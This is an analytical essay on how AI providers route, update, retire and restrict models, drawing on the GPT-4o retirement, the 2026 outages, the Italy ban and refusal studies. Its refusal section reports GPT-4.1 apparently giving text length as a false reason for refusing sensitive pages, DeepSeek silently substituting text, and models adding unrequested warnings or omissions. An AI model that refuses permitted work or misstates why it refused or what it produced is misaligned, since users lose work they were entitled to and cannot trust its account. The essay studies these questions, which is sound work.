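Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies didn't sound like it. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user called lex-au, dates the discovery to September 27, when a post on X reported that ChatGPT was diverting messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The analysis is a critic's own investigation, but OpenAI confirmed its main point. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer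 Simon Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system chose a model separately for each message, and each switch was temporary.

The Decoder noted that this was broader than the acute distress in the earlier post. Someone writing about a divorce may be discussing an emotional topic without being in danger. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying users were angry and that they could not turn the system off. One user complained that the menu of models was now "basically UI theater". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while critics accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

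A person in crisis may be badly served by a model with a history of agreeing with people, and may be unable to choose a better one. But a router that looks for rare emergencies will mostly divert people who aren't in one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of every 100,000 messages show acute distress and that the router correctly judges 95% of messages both with and without it. The router will divert 190 of the 200, along with about 4,990 of the rest, so about 96% of the diverted messages will come from people who aren't in acute distress.

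On October 3 OpenAI announced a further change. It said that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did, and that it would send many of these conversations to that model instead. A post on its user forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes the company as saying that a note reading "Used GPT-5" would sometimes appear under a diverted reply. The note was more useful than the blog post because users learned of the switch when it affected them. But since it would appear only sometimes, users who saw no note couldn't tell whether a reply had been diverted.

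### Whether providers should freeze their models

A caseworker who has learned where a model makes mistakes knows which parts of its letters to check, but an update may make that knowledge out of date. Companies that build on a model have a similar problem. A small change in formatting can break the program that reads the model's answers, and small early differences can add up over a long automated task. Leshin and colleagues also point out a safety argument for freezing a model, which is that earlier safety tests may no longer apply if the model changes silently.

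But freezing a model also preserves its faults. If OpenAI had promised on April 25 never to change GPT-4o without 30 days' notice, hundreds of millions of people would have had a sycophantic model for another month. A frozen model would also remain vulnerable to newly discovered ways around its rules, and announcing a fix in advance could show attackers where to look. A user who prefers the old version may be willing to accept these risks for herself, but what the model helps someone do may harm other people.

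However, a fast change had caused the problem in the April case, so the case doesn't simply favor fast changes. A 30-day waiting period before the update, with the new version open to volunteers, might have exposed the flattery before it reached everyone. OpenAI later proposed an optional testing phase of this kind. A rollback is usually less risky than an update, because it returns people to a version that many of them have already used. So it seems reasonable to require a waiting period for new behavior but not for a rollback or an urgent repair.

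A provider could also freeze only part of the configuration, keeping the weights and system prompt fixed for a stated period while updating the filters to block newly discovered abuses. The caseworker's letters would then keep their style and reasoning, though the model might refuse more or fewer requests without warning. Fewer of the unannounced changes would affect the quality of advice she had already learned to judge.

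In January 2026, OpenAI cut reasoning time to give people faster answers. This was not an emergency repair, so the company could have published a note that day without delaying anything. Eight months earlier, after the April rollback, it had promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not".

### What notice would achieve

A note on January 10 would have given users a reason to compare new answers with old ones, and those who needed careful work could have chosen a longer setting or another provider. Users might have noticed that Extended had become faster too, and reported the mistake before February. Notice would also help researchers identify which of their results predate a change.

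Notice of changes would help developers and employers most, since they can rerun a set of test questions after each announcement. Ordinary users have probably not saved earlier answers and may never read the release notes. They would benefit mainly if someone else tested the model and published the results, or if the notice appeared in the conversation.

Providers can't always describe a change well. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate such differences was still a research problem. This difficulty excuses a vague description, but it doesn't excuse omitting the date or whether the company changed the weights, the system prompt or the reasoning time.

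If OpenAI had announced every new fingerprint, users of gpt-4.1 would have received more than 200 notices in two months, and most would have stopped reading them. A better rule might require providers to notify users when they deliberately change how a model answers, or when their own monitoring finds a lasting, unintended shift in its answers. Outsiders could use the cheap detection methods to check compliance, at least for models they can reach through an API.

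Even when users get good notice of a change, the provider still decides whether to make it. By the end of September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers knew that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a different model from the one they had chosen. They could complain, cancel or ask which model had answered, but they couldn't prevent the switch.

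## Outages, suspensions and retired models

The subscribers whose messages OpenAI diverted in 2025 still got answers, but a user can also get no answer or lose access to the model she was used to. In an outage, the service fails for a large share of its users at once, usually for a few hours. A suspension or block shuts out only one person, firm or country. A retirement permanently removes one model from the service. The caseworker might get through a morning's outage by switching to another provider's model, but switching won't bring back a retired model whose mistakes she had learned to catch.

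### The outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all began failing within 90 minutes of one another on the morning of September 3, 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines the times and explanations in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

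| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | an infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | an outage at its Memphis computing center |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | fix at 8:17 a.m., incident closed at 9:15 a.m. | a routing error |

These times probably overstate the disruption to a typical user, because Anthropic and OpenAI reported "elevated" errors, meaning that more requests than usual failed, but not necessarily all.

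The Claude and Grok failures may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners", other companies that use its computers. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI didn't disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis, and it wasn't clear which partners were affected. But ITPro points out that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. Neither company has confirmed that the failures were connected.

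ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some people on X guessed that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of the outages is consistent with that, but OpenAI did not mention extra traffic. The three largest cloud companies reported no downtime that day.

The cause matters to anyone who keeps a second provider as a backup. Suppose each of the three services is down 1% of the time (an invented figure) and their failures are unrelated. All three would then be down together for a millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. On September 3 they all had problems at once for at least 34 minutes, more than this calculation predicts for sixty years. It may still have been a coincidence. But if providers rent from the same data centers, or if users leaving one failed provider can overload the next, a backup protects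 much less than the calculation suggests.

The benefit of having a second provider that morning depends on which provider failed first. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services were affected at the same time for 93 minutes, counting ChatGPT as down until OpenAI closed the incident. If the fix at 8:17 worked for most people, the overlap was closer to 34 minutes, although OpenAI later recorded another period of errors.

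Someone who normally used Claude, with ChatGPT as a backup, could therefore have kept working for between 80 and 139 of the 173 minutes that Claude had problems. Someone who normally used ChatGPT, with Claude and Grok as backups, would have gained almost nothing, because ChatGPT's problems fell entirely within theirs. Gemini would have been a better backup. Some of its users also complained of failures, but Google never reported an official outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*).

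Another product from the same provider is a poor backup. Claude's website, API and coding tool all had errors that morning. OpenAI traced a separate outage to an update that stopped an internal service from retrieving essential user data, so people had trouble logging in to ChatGPT, the OpenAI API and the coding tool Codex. Pinning a model version doesn't protect a developer from outages, since an unchanged model can still be unreachable.

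A backup also has to be ready beforehand. Ticong writes that an app tied to one provider's API won't switch to another automatically unless its developers have built that in, and suggests that organizations test their plans by temporarily removing the main model and seeing whether people can finish the same task. The caseworker can't set this up in an app that someone else built. 9to5Google reported that Cursor, a coding tool, went down because Claude and Grok were down. Any users who had accounts with other providers would still have lost access to Cursor.

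### Four days without a model

A three-hour outage is too short for researchers to learn much about what people do without a model. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eleven heavy users at KAIST, a South Korean university, to give up AI models for four consecutive working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, reviewed the day each evening, and gave an interview of about an hour afterward. One person didn't follow the rules, which left ten. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

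The researchers asked ten people to write at least five diary entries a day for four days. They collected 200 entries, exactly the minimum, so the total doesn't measure how often people missed the model.

Participants reported that they had underestimated how long their tasks would take without AI. Web searches felt like hard work, because they had to think up keywords and try again when the results were poor. Some lowered their standards, like a graduate student who decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. An English teacher took so much longer to find materials that she changed her schedule or worked overtime. Asking other people for help felt like imposing on them, though two participants found people more helpful than AI.

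Participants also reported benefits. They said that they understood their work better when they had to do the reasoning themselves, and that the results felt more like their own. Some noticed that they had been delegating tasks they considered central to their profession.

Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had organized their work around instant help, not that they had lost skills. The caseworker who can still write six letters a day but has fifteen to write is in the same position. The participants were less sure. All ten said that using AI had got in the way of learning or developing skills, and the junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The study didn't test anyone's skills, so we can't tell from it which account is right.

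The study probably understates the harm of losing a model unexpectedly. The participants had volunteered, could quit, and knew they would have their models back within a week. One put off several tasks until the study was over. Another said she wouldn't have taken part with a coding assignment due, so the design tended to exclude people when they most needed AI. But the researchers chose people who scored as dependent, and a more typical user might barely notice four days without a model.

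### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The block is a rare case in which a large group of workers lost access to a model on the same day without choosing to. The episode is mainly of historical interest, though, because the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's and people had had only a few months to get used to them.

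Two studies of software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code, reached different conclusions about the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began, and found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, although they closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for changes).

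Bonabi and colleagues thought four days was too short, since software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted, and four weeks afterward. To separate its effect from anything else that happened that spring, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (France and Portugal during the ban − France and Portugal before).

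This comparison assumes that, without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as it did in the other two countries. By this estimate, the ban lowered Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among novices. It also lowered developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews, discussions and issue reports increased by 9.6%.

The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of all developers had been using it (a made-up share for illustration), and the ban affected only them, their productivity would have fallen by about 26%.

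The two studies contradict each other most directly on novices. Bonabi and colleagues covered a longer period, which is a good reason to give their study more weight, but they measured productivity by counting new projects, code contributions and requests to merge code, and didn't measure the quality of the code. Without ChatGPT, novices may have written less code but better code. Bonabi and colleagues also treat the use of a new programming language as acquiring a skill, but someone can publish a program in a new language that ChatGPT wrote for them. The result on languages is therefore weak evidence against the experiments in which people did worse alone after using AI.

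### Losing access alone

In an outage, the landlord's lawyer may have lost the same model as the caseworker, and her colleagues will understand if she is late. If only her account stops working, the lawyer still has a model and her deadline doesn't change. The KAIST participants' situation was closer to the second case, because people around them went on using AI. One participant used to think of using AI as cheating but now thought that "you're the only one losing out if you don't".

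A provider might suspend the caseworker because she broke a rule, or because an automated system wrongly flags her letters. A tenant's description of a landlord's threats, for instance, might be flagged as a threat itself. The caseworker might also lose access to a model because of the type of account she has. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who posted during the August 2025 dispute over GPT-4o about being "stuck on a teams account" without access to the model. ChatGPT's team accounts are for businesses, so presumably a manager could have changed this.

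OpenAI and Anthropic let suspended users appeal through an online form, but each company decides appeals against its own suspensions. For an appeal to help the caseworker, the company would have to tell her what she had supposedly done wrong and decide before the tenant's hearing. If she wins three weeks later, the tenant may already have been evicted. Her best remedy is probably to switch to another provider, if her employer allows it and she has copies of her work.

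Changing provider helps less when the block covers a whole country, because a regulator can act against several providers at once and providers choose where to offer their services. Italian users in 2023 had no decision about their own accounts to appeal, because the dispute was between OpenAI and the regulator. They could only wait for the two to resolve it or try to get around the block.

A provider can also withhold a model from the public. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. In June he had called for rigorous testing and auditing of the most advanced models and written that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if the models didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic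 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Blocking a model's release leaves users' work as it was, but withdrawing a released model takes away something people may have built their work around, possibly without notice if the danger is urgent. Users therefore have a reason to want testing done before release. Delaying a release can still put some people at a disadvantage if the provider gives selected customers early access. A charity that isn't selected would have nowhere to appeal, because it was never promised access.

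### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. By Wu's count, which leaves out the original model, no other model was the default for as long. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the launch demonstration and removed it from ChatGPT for most users the same day.

After the #keep4o protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an optional older model. It later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a second removal, which took effect on February 13.

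People who knew how to set up API access could still use GPT-4o, but only an older version than the one ChatGPT users had been protesting the loss of. The API had offered the ChatGPT version as chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed that name on February 17. In March 2025 the company had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a pinned, dated version, but it hadn't done so when Wu wrote, and the newest pinned version of GPT-4o was from November 2024.

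### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and checked each one against ten overlapping categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Most of the rest fitted none of the categories.

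The practical complaints came from people who had spent a long time learning to get good results from GPT-4o. One used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others described the model as a friend or a source of comfort, and for them a better model wasn't a replacement. A user who called the model Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye.

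Nearly half of the posts about practical reliance (93 of 192) also expressed attachment. This overlap complicates any plan to treat the two groups differently, such as keeping an old model for business customers but withdrawing it from people who use it for companionship.

Lai also argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). But a program classified the posts by searching for set phrases, and most of the difference comes from 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 16 of which also used the language of rights. Saying that a change was forced on you is already close to saying that your rights were ignored, so the pattern may reflect the way angry people write more than the reason they began to protest. Lai describes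 it as an association, not a proven cause, although the paper's summary calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst".

Wu's much larger collection of 61,846 posts covers 6,270 accounts and 38 languages. Wu wrote definitions for the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. About 40% of the posts with enough content to classify included a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common were trust or an ongoing relationship (37%), the way the model talked and answered (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). A post could count under two reasons.

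Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a request. The table shows these requests, and a post could again appear more than once.

| Request | Share of posts that asked for something |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behavior, such as routing | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
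| A fairer transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

Requests for an explanation were slightly more common than requests for the model itself, but this order is tentative because the checks on the sorting are unfinished.

Wu has tested only the sorting of reasons, on 200 posts with one human reader, and found moderate to good agreement. Nobody has yet tested the sorting of requests.

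A larger limitation of both studies is that nearly everyone who writes #keep4o wants to keep GPT-4o. Users who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. The most active protesters are also counted many times, since each account in Wu's collection wrote about ten posts on average. Even if every account belonged to a different person, they would be about seven in every million of the 900 million people using ChatGPT each week around that time. Many people who missed the model surely never posted about it, so this doesn't show that few cared. The studies are good evidence of the kinds of loss people experienced, but they provide almost no evidence of how many people experienced them.

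### Why providers retire models

OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* explains that the company evaluates models for capability, safety and usefulness, and retires older ones to focus on "building the most helpful experiences for everyone". Cost is another obvious reason, though the page doesn't mention it. A provider has to keep a model's weights loaded on working servers even if hardly anyone uses it. If the minimum cost were $1 million a month (an invented figure), that would be 10 cents per user with ten million users, but $100 per user with ten thousand. The provider also has to keep testing the old model against new kinds of misuse.

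Cost alone doesn't justify removing a model from people who would pay for it. A provider could offer an old model to its last ten thousand users at $100 a month and see who accepts. It would have less reason to make this offer if it thought the model was bad for them.

OpenAI did have such worries about GPT-4o. It had already had to withdraw one version for flattering people, and Wu reports that it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" on X and expressed the hope that it would die soon. The post has since disappeared and was one employee's opinion, but it is easy to see why users doubted that the company was listening to them.

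Lai quotes a user who wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression and was "my everything". The protesters saw this as a reason to keep the model, but someone worried about emotional reliance could see it as a reason to retire it. Neither study measured users' mental health while they had the model or after they lost it, so neither can show which side is right.

Suddenly removing the model may have been the wrong response, even if users' reliance on it was unhealthy. Those who relied on it most are likely to be harmed most by losing it. Lai describes earlier research by Jaime Banks on the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Its users spoke of the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. A provider worried about reliance could first stop offering the model to new users, so that nobody else becomes attached,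 and give existing users longer to move on. This would cost more than closing the model to everyone at once, and it would be a bad idea if the model were putting people in immediate danger.

OpenAI lets affected users carry earlier conversations over to the new model and adjust its personality. It also points people who are struggling with the change to crisis support, including support in ChatGPT. That may help some of them, although the support in ChatGPT is part of the product they are upset with.

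### Notice and preserved weights

GPT-4o's users got no real notice of its first removal and 15 days' notice of its second. OpenAI doesn't promise a specific notice period on its page about model changes. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That promise is for API developers, who can test a replacement and adapt their programs, so it isn't directly comparable with notice given to chat app users.

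Fifteen days' notice is probably enough for the caseworker. She can give the new model twenty of her old cases, compare the letters, and learn where it goes wrong. A small firm that has built a product around one model may need months. Notice is less useful to people who think no available model can replace the old one. In Wu's collection, nearly half of the posts that asked for a fairer transition also complained that there was no equivalent alternative.

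A provider can also promise not to delete a retired model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore restore a retired model, as OpenAI did in August 2025. But the commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to let anyone use the preserved models, and it doesn't protect users if the company closes.

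Some #keep4o posts asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. Users could then have kept running the model for as long as they could find a machine for it, even if every provider retired it. OpenAI also couldn't have withdrawn the model from the people OpenAI was most worried about.

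## Rules on what a model will discuss

A provider can limit what people do with a model without shutting it down, by setting rules on the subjects it will discuss. If the caseworker's model declined to describe a landlord's threats, she would have to write that part of the letter herself. She might not notice if the model left the threats out without telling her.

### Where the rules sit and what they look like

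A provider can leave material out of the training data or train the model to decline certain requests, and both methods put the rule in the weights. It can also put the rule in the system prompt or a separate filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) treats the form of a refusal as a clue to its source. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many questions, probably comes from a filter. A refusal worded to fit the question probably comes from training, and it may not recur if the user asks again, since a model's answers vary by chance.

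A model can also restrict a subject without refusing outright:

- **Partial answer:** GPT-5 has offered to repeat a text with the graphic parts removed.
- **Added warning:** a model tells a parent that a novel contains mature content, then describes the novel.
- **Redirection:** a model offers a summary, or names an official source, in place of the text the user asked for.
- **Substitution:** DeepSeek's model, asked in 2025 to repeat a passage about Taiwan, produced different text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

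Noels and colleagues call refusals "hard censorship" and silent omissions "soft censorship". They use "censorship" without implying intent, because outsiders usually can't tell whether an omission was deliberate. To find omissions, they compare each model's answer with what most other models mention, so they would miss anything that nearly all models leave out.

### What OpenAI has published

The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, has a section titled "No topic is off limits" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI writes there that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself a form of agenda, and that the model should fully answer, for example, a question about Tiananmen Square. On moral disputes such as euthanasia, the model should by default give relevant context without taking a side, but it should argue for almost any position on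 request, including that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules on contested topics.

OpenAI also instructs the model to leave big personal decisions to the user. In one example, a user wonders whether a relationship is over, and the model should help the person think about what has changed rather than say yes. If the nurse asked whether to take the job in Denver, the model would presumably offer questions and considerations rather than a decision. Some users would feel respected, while others would feel that the model had dodged the question.

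A developer can override the Spec's section on off-limits topics because it has only "guideline" authority, the lowest of the Spec's five levels. The objectivity section is one level higher, but a developer can override that too. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person chatting with it may not know about the instruction. OpenAI promises not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. That promise would cover the caseworker in ChatGPT but not necessarily in the letter-writing app.

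OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send comments, publish criticism, or take part when the company collects public views, but none of these gives them a vote. OpenAI says one such collection of public views led to several changes in September 2025. Anthropic also trains its models on written principles, which it calls a constitution.

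OpenAI put more emphasis on open discussion in February 2025, when it promised freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). But the Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI says its models don't fully match it. The Spec also covers only the model, while people use a product that includes filters as well.

### Testing models on 421 social issues

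In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to check what models refuse. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, using a fixed version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

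Every two weeks, the system sent the words "repeat after me" followed by each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model. It also sent DeepSeek's model the pages in Chinese. It counted a reply as a refusal if it was a safety error or contained a phrase such as "I can't repeat". The system also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags text as potentially harmful.

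| System tested, summer 2025 | Refused or flagged, all topics | Refused or flagged, the 20 Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

GPT-4.1 refused about three times as often as GPT-5, but about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text. Without those, its refusal rate would be about 1.2%, almost the same as GPT-5's. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real cause. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but they recorded it repeating longer pages more than 380 times.

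OpenAI's filter gave violence as the reason for 81.5% of its flags. It flagged a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and many descriptions of television police dramas.

Refusals also changed in ways no company had announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the filter showed no such increase. Each topic had at most ten pages, so a net change of four pages would be enough to produce this rise. GPT-4.1 also repeated 173 of the 3,121 pages in some rounds and refused them in others. DeepSeek's model did this with seven pages in English and three in Chinese.

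The evidence on abortion is better. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals on the topic went from none to 20%, when it began to refuse two pages. GPT-4.1's rose to 30% a week later. The researchers then sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

- It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times.
- It explicitly refused "Abortion", which it had only just begun to refuse, 88 times, and failed to repeat it in less obvious ways the other 12.
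- It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times.
- It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page they included for comparison.

If GPT-4.1 had always explicitly refused "Abortion" 88% of the time, the chance of no explicit refusal in two successive rounds would be only about 1.4% (0.12²), so the model's behavior probably did change. The cause is much less clear. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility of a connection to a bill on abortion medication that Texas legislators passed on September 3, but abortion is in the American news so often that the timing is weak evidence.

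Asking a model to repeat a text is a narrow test. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page on sexual misconduct allegations because the page might be defamatory, and offered a neutral overview instead. The system counts this as a refusal, though GPT-5 would probably have answered a question about the subject. The system also misses cases such as DeepSeek's substituted text about Taiwan. OpenAI has since retired both GPT models from ChatGPT.

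Noels and colleagues used a more ordinary request, "Tell me about" followed by a name, for 2,371 political figures. They tested 14 models from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere in up to six languages, and the models refused 3.3% of the requests. The models date from 2024, but the result suggests that AI Watchman's low refusal rates aren't due only to its unusual request.

### Warnings about challenged books

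Refusals were rarer still in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers put 17 requests to each of six models about each of 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints to American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers (0.07%) were refusals, and 27 of those concerned books that had drawn complaints.

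Whether a book had been challenged affected the models' warnings more than their willingness to answer. Cautionary phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Accurate descriptions of the books probably account for some of this gap. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the rest. The software that sorted the answers also looked for keywords, so it could count a plain description as a warning. The gap was largest, at 19 points, for the request to explain why a book had been challenged, and a correct answer to that would often have to mention explicit content.

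Sexual content is mentioned in 87.5% of the models' answers about the challenged books and 44.5% of their answers about the other books, though some of the latter may only say that the book has none. Yu and colleagues argue from the 87.5% figure that models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are. But the 43-point difference between the two groups of answers is smaller than the 60-point difference between the books themselves, so it is hard to see exaggeration in these figures.

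The way someone asked also affected the answer. The gap in warnings was 13.5 points when the request came from the parent of a 14-year-old and 2.7 points when someone asked for a plot summary. A model that warns parents more than literary critics may be giving both what they want. This difference also means that two people can get different impressions of the same book even if the model refuses neither.

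### Rules that states impose

According to Noels and colleagues, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require such systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The measures also forbid promoting terrorism, discrimination or obscenity, along with false information that the law prohibits. Dai and colleagues think many of DeepSeek's refusals can be understood as compliance with Chinese law. In February 2025, DeepSeek's model refused their request about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. By April, it was answering the English version with substituted text, and counting refusals would have made this look like greater openness.

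A state can also affect models that it doesn't regulate. Noels and colleagues cite research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when asked about them in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censors had already filtered much of the Simplified Chinese text available for training, so the models could have learned to avoid these subjects without any Western company writing a rule.

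In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that United States federal agencies would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" (quoted by Dai and colleagues). This rule covers only government purchases, so it is much weaker than China's. A provider can decline the business, or give the government a separate configuration and leave everyone else's alone. But if separate versions are expensive to maintain, the rule could affect the public's version too.

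The word "neutral" also leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. OpenAI's approved answer to whether taxes on the wealthy should be raised gives arguments on both sides, but an official could still object to which arguments came first. China's rule is just as vague and carries heavier consequences, so a cautious provider there has good reason to block more than the law requires.

### Whether a refusal limits thinking

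A model that declines to discuss something has withheld some text, and a user might complain that this restricts only what the company's software writes. The argument that it also restricts what the user thinks goes like this:

1. Some people now pursue most of their questions with a model's help.
2. When their usual aid won't help with a question, they are less likely to pursue it.
3. So whoever decides what the model will discuss has some influence over which questions these people pursue.

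The second premise is plausible, but these studies don't test it because they didn't record what users did after a refusal. People who lost access to a model altogether provide some indirect support. Some of the KAIST participants settled for lower standards, and people in the fraction experiments tended to skip more problems. But someone who meets a single refusal can rephrase the question or ask another model, and may even become more curious.

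A better objection is that refusals are rare on average, but they cluster by topic. If models decline to discuss challenged books 0.07% of the time, few inquiries can end in refusal. However, a student who asked DeepSeek's model to repeat 50 pages would get about one refusal if the pages were chosen at random from AI Watchman's whole collection, and about 15 if they all came from the Chinese topics. Those 15 would fall on the parts of her subject that the authorities most want people to avoid.

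She could also look elsewhere. Every text that AI Watchman submitted came from Wikipedia, so any reader with access to Wikipedia could have found it. This is a strong reply when a refusal is obvious, because she at least knows there is something to look for, but it is much weaker for substitutions and silent omissions. If a summary of a massacre leaves out who gave the order, she may close the chat believing she has finished her research.

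Providers have been moving away from plain refusals. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the Model Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. Dai and colleagues worry that this will hide restrictions, and they call the less explicit forms deceptive. That seems too harsh when a model openly declines to repeat a passage and offers a summary, because the user knows what she didn't get. The criticism does fit a reply that is presented as the full text but contains only half of it. In either case, falling refusal rates don't show that models have become more open.

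Rules also prevent harm, and sometimes they can do so only by ending the inquiry. Someone working out how to release nerve gas is thinking, and a rule that makes this thinking harder is working as intended. The argument therefore shows that a rule that hinders thinking needs a justification, but not that the rule is wrong.

A rule prevents less when the information is easy to find elsewhere. GPT-5 refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on medical abortion because of "detailed medical instructions or dosages". Anyone could read those details on Wikipedia, so the refusal probably protected few people and stopped few inquiries. Rules do more good and more harm when a model can explain something that a user couldn't easily find or understand alone. This will be true of more subjects as models improve.

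### Limits on long conversations

A provider can also restrict how a model converses, whatever the subject. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that prohibits the model from encouraging people to withdraw from others or to rely on it emotionally. Unlike the section on off-limits topics, this one has root authority, so neither a developer nor a user can override it. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks.

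Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that providers and regulators owe a justification to the people affected by limits on what a model will discuss. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a machine. They say institutions treat long or personal conversations with a model as a sign that the user is confused about what the model is, without first finding out what the user gets from these conversations.

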